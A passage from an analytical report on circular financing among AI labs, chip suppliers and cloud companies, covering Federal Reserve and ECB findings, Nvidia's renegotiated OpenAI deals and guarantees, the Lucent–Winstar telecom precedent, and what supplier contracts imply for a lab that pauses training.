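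But no one is required to describe the whole loop, which is a bigger problem for studying OpenAI because it has not published a prospectus. Outsiders must rely on leaks, press releases and its suppliers' filings. In Anthropic's case, the other companies' filings alone would have revealed only 8 of the 18 ties. If OpenAI's suppliers disclose about as much, any map based on their filings is missing more than half of OpenAI's deals.

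### What the Federal Reserve counted

The Fed's Financial Stability Report of November 2026 was the first to include a section on borrowing for data centers. Lichtenberg reports that by October, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This debt made up about 31% of the year's investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed put the outstanding public debt at more than $1.1 trillion and said that private loans made the total hard to measure.

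The Fed's most quoted figure on off-balance-sheet commitments is $3 trillion for seven technology companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The Fed did not publish a full breakdown, so Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from the companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion.

| Type of promise | Amount | Largest single company |
|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not yet started | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329.1 billion |
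| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707.0 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies, at their maximum | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51.4 billion |

Guarantees, the part most relevant to circular financing, are about 4% of the $3 trillion total. Nvidia signed its Ohio guarantee after the period the Fed's chart covers, and including it raises the share to about 7%. Nearly all the rest is what the seven companies will owe for their own buildings, chips, energy and other supplies, so the total is much larger than the amount of circular financing.

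Microsoft has to pay for a data center it has leased even if OpenAI no longer wants the computing inside it. The more leases and supply contracts a cloud company has signed based on a lab's orders, the less it can afford to let the lab out of its contract.

Adding rent and guarantees can easily count the same money twice. At the Ohio campus, OpenAI owes rent and Nvidia guarantees part of it, paying only if OpenAI doesn't, so the two sums should not be added. At its Louisiana campus, Meta could owe both the rent and the guarantee, so adding them correctly gives the most it could owe, although both depend on what happens to the same buildings.

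Adding Anthropic's $895 billion to the Fed's $3 trillion would be a worse mistake, because it would count some of the same computing twice. If Microsoft rents a building to serve Anthropic, the Fed's figure includes the lease and the $895 billion includes Anthropic's payments for the computing. A sensible total counts only one set of obligations, such as what the labs owe the cloud companies, and leaves out what the cloud companies owe everyone else.

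### Who would bear the losses

High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier debt. The largest US bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure connected to the boom in some way, but EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that this covers large technology firms, private credit vehicles and utilities as well as data center developers. The banks would lose only a fraction of that amount even in a bad slump.

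Barr was fairly calm about direct losses because the debt behind the boom was still limited and the largest banks had plenty of capital. He worried more that heavily indebted hedge funds might have to sell quickly. He also warned that investors may sell more when they can't tell who is exposed. By that argument, the gaps in the filings are themselves a risk, because if a lab announced a pause, shareholders might sell their shares in every company it could conceivably owe money.

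Between September and October 2026, the New York Fed asked 23 market contacts about threats to financial stability, and 20 of them (87%) named AI, up from 10 of 20 (50%) in the spring. This widely reported survey is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because the samples were small and not every respondent who named AI meant circular financing. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists cyberattacks and a slowdown in AI earnings among their worries, alongside complex financing.

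The ECB reached a similar view in its November review. It called AI financing "opaque" because the companies own stakes in each other and have promised to buy from and fund each other. It thought euro area banks had little direct exposure to a fall in AI asset prices but could still suffer through their links with investment funds and other non-banks.

The International Monetary Fund described the underlying problem as "wrong-way risk" in its October stability report, which Francis quotes. A supplier's shares in a lab and its loans to the lab lose value at the same time as its expected sales to the lab fall. Ordinary investors can hold shares in one company to cushion losses on another, but a supplier that invests in its own customer adds to its exposure to the same company.

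### A slump compared with a pause

All these institutions are studying what would happen if demand for AI disappointed. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, said in November that its staff had started modeling AI scenarios, which run from a growth boom to a disappointment. A lab that stopped by choice is a different case, but under the contracts a missed payment mostly has the same effect whether the lab ran out of customers or had doubts about safety.

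The closest match to a slump is a pause in purchases by all the large labs at once. Chipmakers would lose orders, their shares would fall, and lenders would become unsure what the used chips were worth. One large difference is that the labs would still have paying customers, so they could keep up their minimum payments for a while. The cloud companies and their lenders would therefore suffer less than the chipmakers.

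A training pause at a single lab looks nothing like the central banks' scenarios at first. If it eventually drove customers to rivals, only that lab would suffer a slump, and the cloud companies could rent its machines to someone else.

### Whether the loops inflate demand

Smith separates two fears about circular deals. One is that they tie the companies' fortunes together, which is the central banks' concern. The other is that they mislead investors by making revenue look bigger than it is.

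The labs use the computing, so the AI deals are not fraudulent round trips, and even Baker does not object to every investment in a customer. A real sale that would not have happened without the seller's money is harder to judge. Paul Krugman, whom Smith quotes, thinks circular flows could be a warning sign of such sales, given how fast the companies are adding capacity.

Francis quotes Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, as saying in September that the arrangement was not circular because Nvidia put in "a little bit of money" and far more came back. He was right about the proportions. In the invented loop, the provider puts in 10 and the lab promises 35. But his argument only concerns Nvidia's dependence on its own money. Barr points out that the investments are small for the suppliers but essential for the smaller companies that receive them. A small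 investment can support a much larger sale if the recipient uses it to attract other lenders and investors.

While chips are scarce, sales figures can't show how much demand would survive without suppliers' support, because Nvidia could sell the same chips without funding anyone. If supply caught up, Nvidia's sales would start to depend on the orders it funds, because no other buyers would be waiting to replace them.

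The worry is partly about how much AI would have to earn. The consultancy Bain, which Francis cites, estimates that the buildout needs an AI market of $6 trillion a year by 2031, while today's uses would reach $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion. This forecast could be badly wrong in either direction, but if it is roughly right, most of the computing now on order is for products that hardly exist yet, many of which would need stronger models.

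### How much of the spending outside customers cover

The share of a lab's operating costs that its outside customers pay for is more useful to know than whether a deal is circular. This share is the lab's revenue, minus whatever its investors and suppliers paid it, divided by its operating costs. A lab at 100% could stay its present size without any new money from suppliers. At 30%, it would have to find the other 70% elsewhere or shrink.

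OpenAI's figures are for 2025. For Anthropic, Fortune reported an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, which puts its costs at about $17.6 billion. The table gives Anthropic two scores, one assuming that its owners supply none of its revenue and one assuming that they supply 9%, as OpenAI's owners did.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.07 billion | $17.0 billion |
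| Revenue from investors | $1.17 billion | Between zero and $1.5 billion, by assumption |
| Operating costs | $34.0 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Share of costs that outside customers covered | 35% | 88% to 97% |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the industry's revenue grew enormously between the two periods, but they show how much labs can differ in their dependence on outside money. In 2025, OpenAI needed investors to keep operating at its existing size, so a supplier that withheld money had real power over it. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's customers were paying nearly all its running costs, and the suppliers' money mainly paid for growth.

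A lab that passes the test on today's costs may still need to grow to pay the bills it has already agreed to. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, it would cover only about 65% of the $105 billion a year in commitments that falls due on average up to 2030, even before staff costs.

The test is imperfect because it counts a startup that spends venture capital on a lab's models as an outside customer, even if Nvidia provided some of the capital. A lab can also improve its score by cutting research, so a training pause would probably raise the score at first. The score would start to fall when customers left for better models, or when the next data center opened and the lab had to start paying rent on it.

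## What happened when the deals were renegotiated

A lab whose revenue doesn't cover its commitments has to raise money, shrink or ask its suppliers for different terms. Several of the big deals changed in 2025 and 2026, which gives some idea of how firmly they commit the companies involved. Most of the changes came before anyone had signed a binding contract.

### The end of the letter of intent

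Nvidia's offer to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI never became a contract. In its quarterly report of November 2025, Nvidia warned shareholders that it might not reach a definitive agreement, or might not invest on the terms it expected. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that the plan had stalled. Its sources said Huang had told people in the industry that the $100 billion was never binding, and had privately complained that OpenAI's business lacked discipline. Huang denied being unhappy with OpenAI and said Nvidia would still invest a great deal.

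In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares in a funding round that also included Amazon. CNBC reported that the investment did not depend on deployment milestones, so OpenAI no longer had to install each gigawatt of Nvidia systems before Nvidia paid. OpenAI still planned to use five gigawatts of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, three for inference and two for training.

The new deal offered OpenAI $70 billion less, but OpenAI could collect the remaining $30 billion in exchange for shares alone. Under the original offer, it would have had to buy about $105 billion of chips to collect its first $30 billion. The smaller deal was better for a lab that wanted the freedom to slow down, but worse if it wanted ten gigawatts as fast as possible.

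The rest of the money does not seem to have come in some other way. By the end of July 2026, Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other model makers combined, according to *The AI industry's favorite lender is back in business* (Nolan, 2026).

Nvidia appears to have been the party that wanted to withdraw. The episode is good evidence that a supplier can drop a letter of intent without losing much, but weak evidence about what happens when a lab wants to leave a signed contract.

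### Three weeks in the Ohio talks

By July 2026 Nvidia was discussing far more support for OpenAI than it had offered the previous September. Bass and Hsu report in *Nvidia’s $1 trillion deals revive fear of AI circular financing* that the company was considering a guarantee of up to $250 billion on a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio and discussing financing $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases. Their sources cautioned that the talks were at an early stage and could collapse.

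Nvidia's shares were down 4.5% by late morning on July 27, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*. With the company worth around $5 trillion, that was a paper loss of about $225 billion, nearly as much as the largest guarantee under discussion. Nvidia had announced other large deals within days, so the Ohio talks may not explain the whole fall.

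The price of credit default swaps on Nvidia's bonds also jumped. These contracts work like insurance, paying out if a company fails to repay its debt. Axios reports that it was the biggest rise within a single day since active trading in the swaps began the previous November.

Three weeks later, Nvidia signed for much less. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) describes an intermediate step on August 14, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had cut the figure to under $120 billion. The total fell by 58%, but so did the amount of computing it covered.

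| Date in 2026 | Maximum guarantee | Computing covered | Maximum per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 27, reported talks | $250 billion | 10 gigawatts | $25.0 billion |
| August 14, reported talks | Under $120 billion | Not reported | Unknown |
| August 17, signed | $105 billion | 4.25 gigawatts | $24.7 billion |

Nvidia barely changed the amount it would risk per gigawatt, if the July proposal covered the same kinds of cost as the final one. It mainly stopped promising to support the gigawatts that SB Energy would build last. Nvidia kept an option to support another 3.75 gigawatts, which at the same rate would add about $93 billion and bring the total to $198 billion. The cut was therefore partly a postponement that lets Nvidia decide later whether OpenAI still looks like a good risk.

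The August agreement did not include the $350 billion of chip financing. Hong reports that Nvidia, in its investor materials, puts the full cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion. At that cost, OpenAI and its partners need $213 billion to $255 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia's guarantee would support less than half of that amount.

Nvidia scaled back the guarantee after Kress, its finance chief, grew skeptical, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Dina's *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (2026). No published account describes OpenAI asking for a smaller one. One person told Reuters that Kress and her staff had clashed with Huang and the sales team over several risky financing deals, including investments in OpenAI and the cloud company Lambda (*Colette Kress, the CFO who challenged Huang's bets, is Nvidia's interim CEO*, republished by Tuoi Tre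 News, 2026). The fall in the share price presumably strengthened her case, though this isn't in either article.

In November Kress said the guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). If a project stalls before then, Nvidia owes nothing. Kress called this a clarification of existing terms. If OpenAI stopped ordering chips before a phase reached that point, it could leave SB Energy without the guarantee its lenders were counting on.

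### AMD's first gigawatt

AMD and OpenAI planned to start deploying the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD was shipping the MI450 by November, so the start was roughly on time. The public terms set no date for finishing the gigawatt.

Because shipments were so recent, AMD had probably not delivered the whole gigawatt by early December. If so, none of OpenAI's warrant shares had vested. Unless the redacted terms allow for late deliveries, a delay by AMD would leave OpenAI less time before the warrant expires, just as a pause by OpenAI would.

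### Plans that OpenAI changed itself

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company had computing commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was now telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending by 2030, to bring its plans closer to its expected revenue.

The second figure is 57% lower than the first, but the two cover different periods. The first averages $175 billion a year, and the second averages $120 billion, or 31% less, if it covers the five years from 2026 to 2030. Even 31% may overstate the change, because a company building data centers usually spends more in the later years of a plan. OpenAI would have needed a supplier's consent to lower a take-or-pay commitment, though not to lower a target, and the reported figures don't show whether it sought that consent.

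In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped a plan to expand their campus in Abilene, Texas, because talks over financing had dragged on and OpenAI's needs had changed. OpenAI said it would put the planned capacity at other sites. Meta was soon considering the space, which helps explain why nobody seems to have fought to hold OpenAI to the plan. The part of the campus OpenAI was already using was not affected.

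### The price Microsoft charged

OpenAI's October 2025 deal with Microsoft, which freed it to buy computing from other clouds, is the clearest case of a lab getting out of a signed obligation. In the same deal, OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Azure and the companies settled Microsoft's stake in the restructured OpenAI, so the spending commitment was not solely in exchange for the right to use other clouds.

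Microsoft gave up control over where OpenAI bought its computing in exchange for a promise that OpenAI would buy more. A lab that wanted to pause purchases would have trouble offering the same trade. It could promise to buy more later, which would preserve the supplier's total sales but leave the lab with a larger bill when the pause ended. If the lab meant to pause until a safety problem was solved, it might not know when it could start paying.

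xAI found another way to shed computing when it leased the whole of its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic. Matsuoka adds that xAI then signed further leases with Google and the startup Reflection AI, and that the value of neoclouds fell sharply once xAI and Meta began renting out their machines. xAI had bought its chips before the rise in memory prices, which made them attractive to rent out. It was a commercial decision, and the computing went to other companies that develop AI. A lab that leased out its machines during a training pause could cover much of its costs this way while helping a competitor to train.

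Some delays have causes outside the deals. Local opposition stopped or delayed about 45 US data center projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research group Data Center Watch cited in 艾 (2026), *英伟达对客户融资担保上限达1180亿美元*, an analysis for the Chinese outlet Economic Observer. A delay affects a chipmaker waiting for a building to open in much the same way whether residents or the lab caused it. The cause matters to the lab because a right to cancel late capacity, like the one Anthropic has with Microsoft, does not cover delays the lab chose.

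### Nvidia's change of chief executive

NVIDIA announced Huang's resignation on November 12, 2026, with immediate effect, and made Kress interim chief executive. The cause was a personal scandal that raised national security questions and was unrelated to customer financing. The board reinstated Huang on November 23, apparently at President Trump's urging, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026).

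Nvidia had already begun to pull back, so an unexpected change of leader is not a good test of how far the financing depended on one person. Dina, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Huang and Kress began to question the returns on some deals about a month after announcing a financing program in July. Huang asked staff for a way to judge whether guarantees for smaller companies were worth giving, and by the end of August Nvidia had paused some deals in progress.

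Huang had learned that the big cloud providers planned to use other chips, which left Nvidia committed to buying more wafers and memory than it needed and might have given it a reason to finance more customers. But by October he was talking as though chips were scarce again, and he told neocloud executives in Berlin to collect payment upfront from their customers. People who heard the remarks said Huang told them "I don't even need you guys" and that Elon Musk would take all the capacity.

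Nvidia's disclosures show less restraint than these accounts suggest. Its maximum exposure under guarantees rose from $108.5 billion in the previous quarterly report to $118 billion on October 25, according to 艾. Both totals include $105 billion for Ohio, so the rest grew from $3.5 billion to $13 billion in a quarter when Nvidia was reportedly putting deals on hold. Nvidia may have agreed to some of the new guarantees before the pullback began. It had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

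Kress ran Nvidia for 11 days. She told analysts that it was taking "a very strong look" at which companies it would help to finance, but Technopolis News reports that she denied changing the policy. The contracts take months to negotiate, so her tenure was too short to show much effect on them, and none of the accounts describes Nvidia withdrawing a signed commitment to a lab.

Customers worried anyway. *'That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was'* (Gioino, 2026) takes its headline from a remark about neoclouds' guarantees made on the day Huang resigned. The legal terms were the same as the week before, so the lost value was probably the hope that Nvidia would keep doing more than its contracts required. Nolan quotes Musk as writing that many of Nvidia's critical deals were "a handshake with Jensen" and that some would be lost. Musk had signed a petition for Huang's return and had reason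 to exaggerate, but either side can easily change an informal deal.

The labs were better placed than the neoclouds. *AI발 금융위험 경고한 미연준, 17일 엔비디아 첫 시험대* (이, 2026) lists the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nscale and Firmus as the first companies that would suffer if Nvidia cut its support. OpenAI receives the largest sums but has more ways to raise money. A lab could still be affected if a neocloud it rents from could not finance its next data center.

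Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% on the day Huang returned. Two days later, the prices of default swaps on Nvidia, CoreWeave and Oracle reached records, according to 艾. CoreWeave's reached 15.34% a year, so insuring $10 million of its debt for a year cost about $1.5 million. Shareholders gain if Nvidia's support sells more chips, but lenders mostly see more debt and guarantees. But swap prices rose together for all three companies, so lenders were probably more worried about AI borrowing in general than about Huang.

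Analysts disagree about what Huang will do. 艾 reports that Paul Meeks, a technology analyst, expects him to take a looser approach than Kress's, while Ruben Roy, an analyst at an investment bank, thinks regulators' scrutiny will keep Nvidia from quickly resuming customer credit on the old scale. Kress is again reporting to Huang, and Umoh asks in *The career dilemma facing Nvidia’s executive bench after Jensen Huang’s return* how freely she will now challenge his plans. Her willingness to do so matters for OpenAI because her doubts seem to have shaped the Ohio deal.

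Nvidia is also negotiating with investors who would finance its customers. In August it signed a memorandum with six financial institutions to raise more than $500 billion for those customers from outside investors, but by November 19 the investors had not put in any money. Huang had offered to cover up to 25% of a project's value if the equipment lost its worth. Some investors want Nvidia to cover more, and Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's chips already covers about 85%. If Nvidia agreed to similar terms, it would lose more in a pause that lowered the price of used chips, so it would have a stronger reason to oppose a pause.

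### What a lab asking for a pause could expect

The reported reasons for these changes were the cost of financing, doubts about a customer's credit, expected revenue and the wish to buy elsewhere. None of the changes was a safety pause. A lab may have postponed an order over safety concerns but given a commercial reason, or agreed the delay privately. Confidentiality clauses like the one in AMD's warrant would make such a case hard to find.

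The commercial cases suggest that a supplier would negotiate. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle all accepted different terms from a customer they wanted to keep, and a contract that lets the two sides amend it lets them do so for any reason. If a lab asked for a year's delay because of a dangerous result in testing, its supplier would lose roughly the same sales as if the reason were a late power line.

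But the supplier would also have to guess what would happen next. A late power line eventually gets finished, but a lab that has stopped once for safety might stop again, and its announcement might lead regulators or other labs to act. The supplier could therefore reasonably treat the request as a sign of lower sales for years. Past renegotiations don't show whether it would then insist on being paid in full or prefer a quiet delay to a public dispute.

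Nvidia's two retreats are also a poor guide to what would happen if a lab tried to renegotiate. In both cases, Nvidia was the investor and reduced an offer it had not yet signed. Anthropic has signed its minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so to reduce them it would have to ask those companies to give up payments they are already owed.

How much a supplier could give up would depend on its finances. Microsoft could let a lab skip a year's payments without much trouble. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's operations brought in $2.0 billion of cash, while it spent $9.4 billion on property and equipment and raised $10.3 billion by issuing debt. Its net interest bill for the quarter was $846 million, and it would still owe its lenders interest if a lab stopped paying.

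## The telecom companies whose suppliers financed them, 1998–2002

Critics of the AI deals most often compare them to the telecom boom, when equipment makers lent heavily to their own customers and then ran short of cash. The best-documented lender is Lucent Technologies, which AT&T spun off in 1996 and which sold switches, radios, optical equipment and software to telephone companies. In the late 1990s its customers included new carriers building networks to compete with the established ones. The new carriers needed equipment long before they had enough subscribers to pay for it, so the suppliers lent them the money.

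### What the suppliers lent

Lucent Technologies' annual report, *Form 10-K* (2001), lists the loans and guarantees the company had promised its customers separately from the amounts they had used. The figures are in billions of dollars.

| | September 2000 | September 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn by customers | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Available but not drawn | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Promised but not yet available | 2.2 | 0.9 |
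| Total | 8.1 | 5.3 |

Accounts of the period usually quote Lucent's $8.1 billion in total commitments, although customers had drawn only a quarter of that. Over the next year the commitments fell by a third, but the amount drawn rose by half. Customers draw on a supplier's credit line when nobody else will lend to them, so the supplier's exposure can grow while it is trying to lend less.

Other suppliers lent less. *Circular Financing* (Tunguz, 2025), an investor's comparison of the two booms, puts Nortel's customer financing at $3.1 billion, of which $1.4 billion was outstanding, and Cisco's promised loans at $2.4 billion. According to Kahn, customer financing at Nortel and Cisco exceeded 10% of annual sales just before the crash, and at the five largest equipment makers it totaled more than 123% of their combined earnings.

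Lucent had planned to sell most of its loans to banks and other investors. In September 2000 its executives met with Bank of New York, hoping to sell it one of the largest, a loan to Winstar, but the financial market collapsed that day and the sale fell through.

### Winstar's credit line

Winstar Communications sold telephone and internet service to office buildings, connecting them by radio through rooftop antennas. Its dealings with Lucent are unusually well documented because they ended in a 21-day trial. Judge Rosenthal (2005), in *Shubert v. Lucent Technologies Inc. (In Re Winstar Communications, Inc.)*, quotes many of the internal emails.

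In October 1998 Lucent gave Winstar a $2 billion credit line, secured by nearly all of Winstar's assets, though Winstar could owe no more than $500 million at a time. Winstar agreed to buy 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that. If it bought less, it would owe a surcharge of up to $3 million a year, according to Judge Sloviter's 2009 appeals court opinion in *In re Winstar Communications*.

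At first the arrangement worked. In May 2000 Winstar repaid the roughly $1.2 billion it had borrowed, mainly with bank loans and money from investors. Lucent then opened a second $2 billion credit line, which let Winstar owe up to $1 billion at a time. The new agreement capped Winstar's capital spending at $1.3 billion a year. If Winstar owed more than $500 million, Lucent could send a notice requiring it to refinance the debt.

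### The pressure to keep buying

Winstar's purchases from Lucent averaged eight times as much in the last month of a quarter as in other months, because Lucent wanted the sales in its quarterly results. In September 2000 a Lucent sales email described Winstar's managers as "vehement that they are out of money". Winstar already had $87 million of unused products in its warehouses. David Ackerman, one of the managers, was trying to cut another $70 million of spending, after an earlier cut of $117 million, to stay under the cap.

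Lucent wanted about $110 million of orders that quarter. It also owed Winstar money, because Winstar's staff were building the network as Lucent's subcontractor. On September 21 Lucent refused to pay a $65.5 million bill for that work. Winstar's president warned that this would make it harder to help Lucent with its quarterly results. Six days later Lucent accepted the bill on new conditions, and Winstar committed to about $212 million of purchases for the quarter.

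In one of the deals, Winstar agreed to pay Lucent $135 million for software, of which it could use less than $20 million worth. Lucent had first proposed $25 million and raised the figure in less than nine days. It promised Winstar credits to help pay for the software. The sale accounted for 26% of Lucent's profit for the quarter, until an internal investigation led Lucent to reverse it.

The September purchases, which Lucent's sales staff had wanted, also took Winstar over its spending cap and the $500 million debt threshold. This gave Lucent's finance staff the right to demand refinancing.

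### The refusal and the bankruptcy

Lucent drafted the refinancing notice in October but did not send it. An internal memo warned that Winstar would probably have to disclose the notice, which could frighten off new investors. Rosenthal found that Lucent deliberately waited until new money had come in. Siemens, a competing supplier, agreed to lend Winstar $200 million, which the credit agreement required Winstar to pass on to Lucent. Winstar asked to keep at least half. Lucent threatened to cut off all further credit, and Lucent received $188.2 million on December 7.

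Winstar asked for another $62.3 million later that month. Lucent's finance chief objected, but her colleagues consulted the company's lawyers and concluded that Winstar had a right to the money, and Lucent paid. In March 2001 Winstar asked for another $62.1 million. This time Lucent refused because Winstar had not submitted a "task order", a form that neither company had used for two years. The judge called this a ruse to get better terms.

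Lucent's spokesperson gave a different account at the time, saying that Winstar had missed several extended payment deadlines and broken its financial covenants, according to InternetNews' *Winstar Defaults, Faces Bankruptcy*. Winstar had also just missed about $75 million in interest payments. CNNfn's *Winstar files bankruptcy* (2001) reported that the company filed for bankruptcy on April 18, 2001, and sued Lucent for $10 billion the same day. Winstar owed about $5 billion at the end of February, according to Home Media Magazine's *Winstar Files for Bankruptcy* (2001). The payment Lucent refused was just over 1% of that, so the refusal probably hastened a failure that was coming anyway.

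Lucent set aside $2.2 billion for bad debts and customer financing in fiscal 2001. About $1.3 billion of that was for three customers, including Winstar and the Australian carrier One.Tel. By September, Lucent had reserves equal to 70% of the financing its customers had drawn. Tunguz puts the Winstar write-off at $700 million. Lucent claimed nearly $1 billion from Winstar, which was bankrupt, and settled the part of the claim secured on equipment and other assets for about $21 million.

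In 2005 the bankruptcy court ordered Lucent to pay $244 million plus interest, mostly the $188.2 million from December 2000, according to InternetNews' *Lucent Loses First Round of Bankruptcy Suit*. A US bankruptcy court can normally reclaim only payments that a company made in the 90 days before it filed, or in the year before if the creditor was an "insider". Lucent argued that it had merely driven a hard bargain. The appeals court disagreed in 2009, holding that a supplier able to make a customer buy things it didn't need was not dealing at arm's length.

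### How Lucent treated a customer that was slowing down

Winstar faced a surcharge of at most $3 million a year for buying too little from Lucent, and Lucent never charged it. Lucent still got $212 million of orders from Winstar in one quarter, because Winstar could not do without the next payment from Lucent. A supplier can therefore have more power over a customer than the penalties in their contract suggest. For example, AMD's warrant has no penalty for stopping after the first gigawatt, but a lab that also needed a loan or scarce chips from its supplier might find it hard to refuse to place another order.

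Lucent's staff disagreed about Winstar. Salespeople wanted more orders, while the finance department wanted the loans off Lucent's books. For a while, Lucent pressed Winstar to buy more and borrow less at the same time. The conflict closely resembles the one reported at Nvidia between Colette Kress and the sales team.

Lucent was also in trouble. Its revenue fell 26% in the last quarter of 2000, partly because it had become more selective about financing customers, its finance chief told investors, according to InternetNews. In February 2001 the company needed $6.5 billion of new financing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lucent Secures $6.5 Billion in New Financing*. A richer supplier might have given Winstar more time, but might also have kept selling to it for longer.

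Winstar is an extreme case, famous partly because the lawsuit exposed the emails. Lucent treated other customers irregularly too. The SEC accused its employees of using undisclosed side agreements, credits and other incentives to win sales in at least ten transactions in fiscal 2000. Most supplier loans of the period left no comparable record, so it is hard to tell how often lenders behaved this way.

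### Lucent in 2000 and Nvidia in 2026

Nvidia is the natural comparison because it sells the equipment and supports its buyers' credit. The table compares Nvidia's latest quarterly sales, multiplied by four, with Lucent's sales of $33.6 billion in fiscal 2000. This method makes the comparison more favorable to Nvidia because its sales are growing so fast.

| Measure | Telecom, around 2000 | AI, 2026 |
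|---|---|---|
| Financing promised, as a share of the supplier's yearly sales | Lucent, 24% | Nvidia, 25%, counting only guarantees at their maximum |
| Financing compared with yearly profit | Five largest suppliers, over 123% | Nvidia, 45%, on the same basis |
| Supplier's cash or profit | Lucent, about $0.3 billion of operating cash flow in a year | Nvidia, $65.3 billion of net profit in a quarter |
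| Customers' revenue | Growth slowing by 2001 | Anthropic's up about 47% in a quarter |
| Use of installed capacity | Much of the fiber idle | Computing scarce |
| Life of the equipment | Decades for fiber, less for electronics | Four to six years in most accounts, perhaps one to three in heavy use |

Nvidia's promises equal 25% of its sales, roughly the same proportion as Lucent's. That figure leaves out the shares Nvidia owns in customers and its $36 billion of commitments to rent computing from cloud companies. Tunguz calculated 67% in 2025, but most of that was Nvidia's $100 billion offer to OpenAI, which never became a contract.

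Nvidia differs from Lucent mainly in its profits. It earned $125 billion over its last two reported quarters, enough to pay every guarantee in full, while Lucent would have needed decades of its 2000 cash flow to cover its commitments. A slump would cut Nvidia's profits just as the guarantees came due, but Nvidia would enter it in a far stronger financial position than Lucent did.

Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers are more worrying than all its guarantees, because it could lose more on unwanted chips and memory if customers stopped ordering. These commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), and now equal about six quarters of profit.

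Nvidia's sales are also shifting toward customers other than the largest cloud companies. Those companies bought $60.1 billion of its data center products in the latest quarter and can mostly pay from their own profits. Other customers bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Based on the growth rates in the same summary, their share of data center sales rose from about 31% to 44%. Not all of these sales are risky, because the group includes ordinary businesses as well as neoclouds. But the neoclouds depend on borrowing, and they are the closest match to Winstar.

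### Idle fiber and idle chips

The telecom companies built far more network capacity than anyone used. Tunguz cites a figure that less than 0.002% of fiber capacity was in use, but this exaggerates the glut because it seems to compare actual traffic with what the fiber could theoretically carry with equipment up to 60,000 times faster. Still, plenty of fiber was unused, whereas in 2026 AI companies rent each other's spare machines. This difference is the best argument against the analogy between telecom and AI, although scarcity today doesn't guarantee demand for the data centers due to open in 2028.

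AI chips, however, lose value faster than fiber. A carrier could leave fiber unused for ten years and still use it later, but a lab that switches off its chips for a year loses a good part of their useful life. At New Street Research's estimate of $35 billion of chips per gigawatt, an idle gigawatt loses $7 billion in value a year if the chips last five years, and almost $12 billion if they last three. Before 2020, the big cloud companies assumed that servers lasted about three years, and most now assume five or six. If three years is closer to the truth for AI chips, lenders' collateral will be worth much less than they expect.

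Fraud made the telecom losses worse, but no fraud has been found at Nvidia. The SEC is looking into Nvidia's accounting, but the inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*.

### Running out of money and choosing to stop

Winstar and the other failed carriers stopped buying because they ran out of money. Tunguz counts 47 bankruptcies among the new local carriers between 2000 and 2003, and reports that suppliers failed to collect between a third and four-fifths of their loans. These figures help estimate what suppliers and creditors lose when a customer stops buying, but they are much less useful for judging whether a solvent lab could choose to stop.

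Lucent's threats worked because Winstar needed the next $65 million within weeks, whereas Anthropic has plenty of cash after its listing. But in a pause, Anthropic's solvency would also mean that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could demand their minimum payments in full, whereas Lucent could recover only a small part of what Winstar owed.

Even carriers with money slowed their spending in 2001. Lucent Technologies described carriers cutting capital spending and keeping the projects that would bring in revenue soonest, and it expected large, established carriers to fare best. Those companies had subscribers and other sources of finance, so unlike Winstar, they did not depend on Lucent for their next payment. But their growth was slowing, and most of their competitors were cutting back too. An AI lab that paused spending while its sales were still rising would give up business that its rivals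 wanted.

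## What the labs and their backers say about pausing

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus is the most carefully checked public statement by a lab on slowing AI development. US securities law makes a company liable for misleading investors, so lawyers check a prospectus far more closely than they would an executive's essay.

Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty would help the directors defend a pause if a shareholder sued, but it neither requires a pause nor specifies how much profit they should give up.

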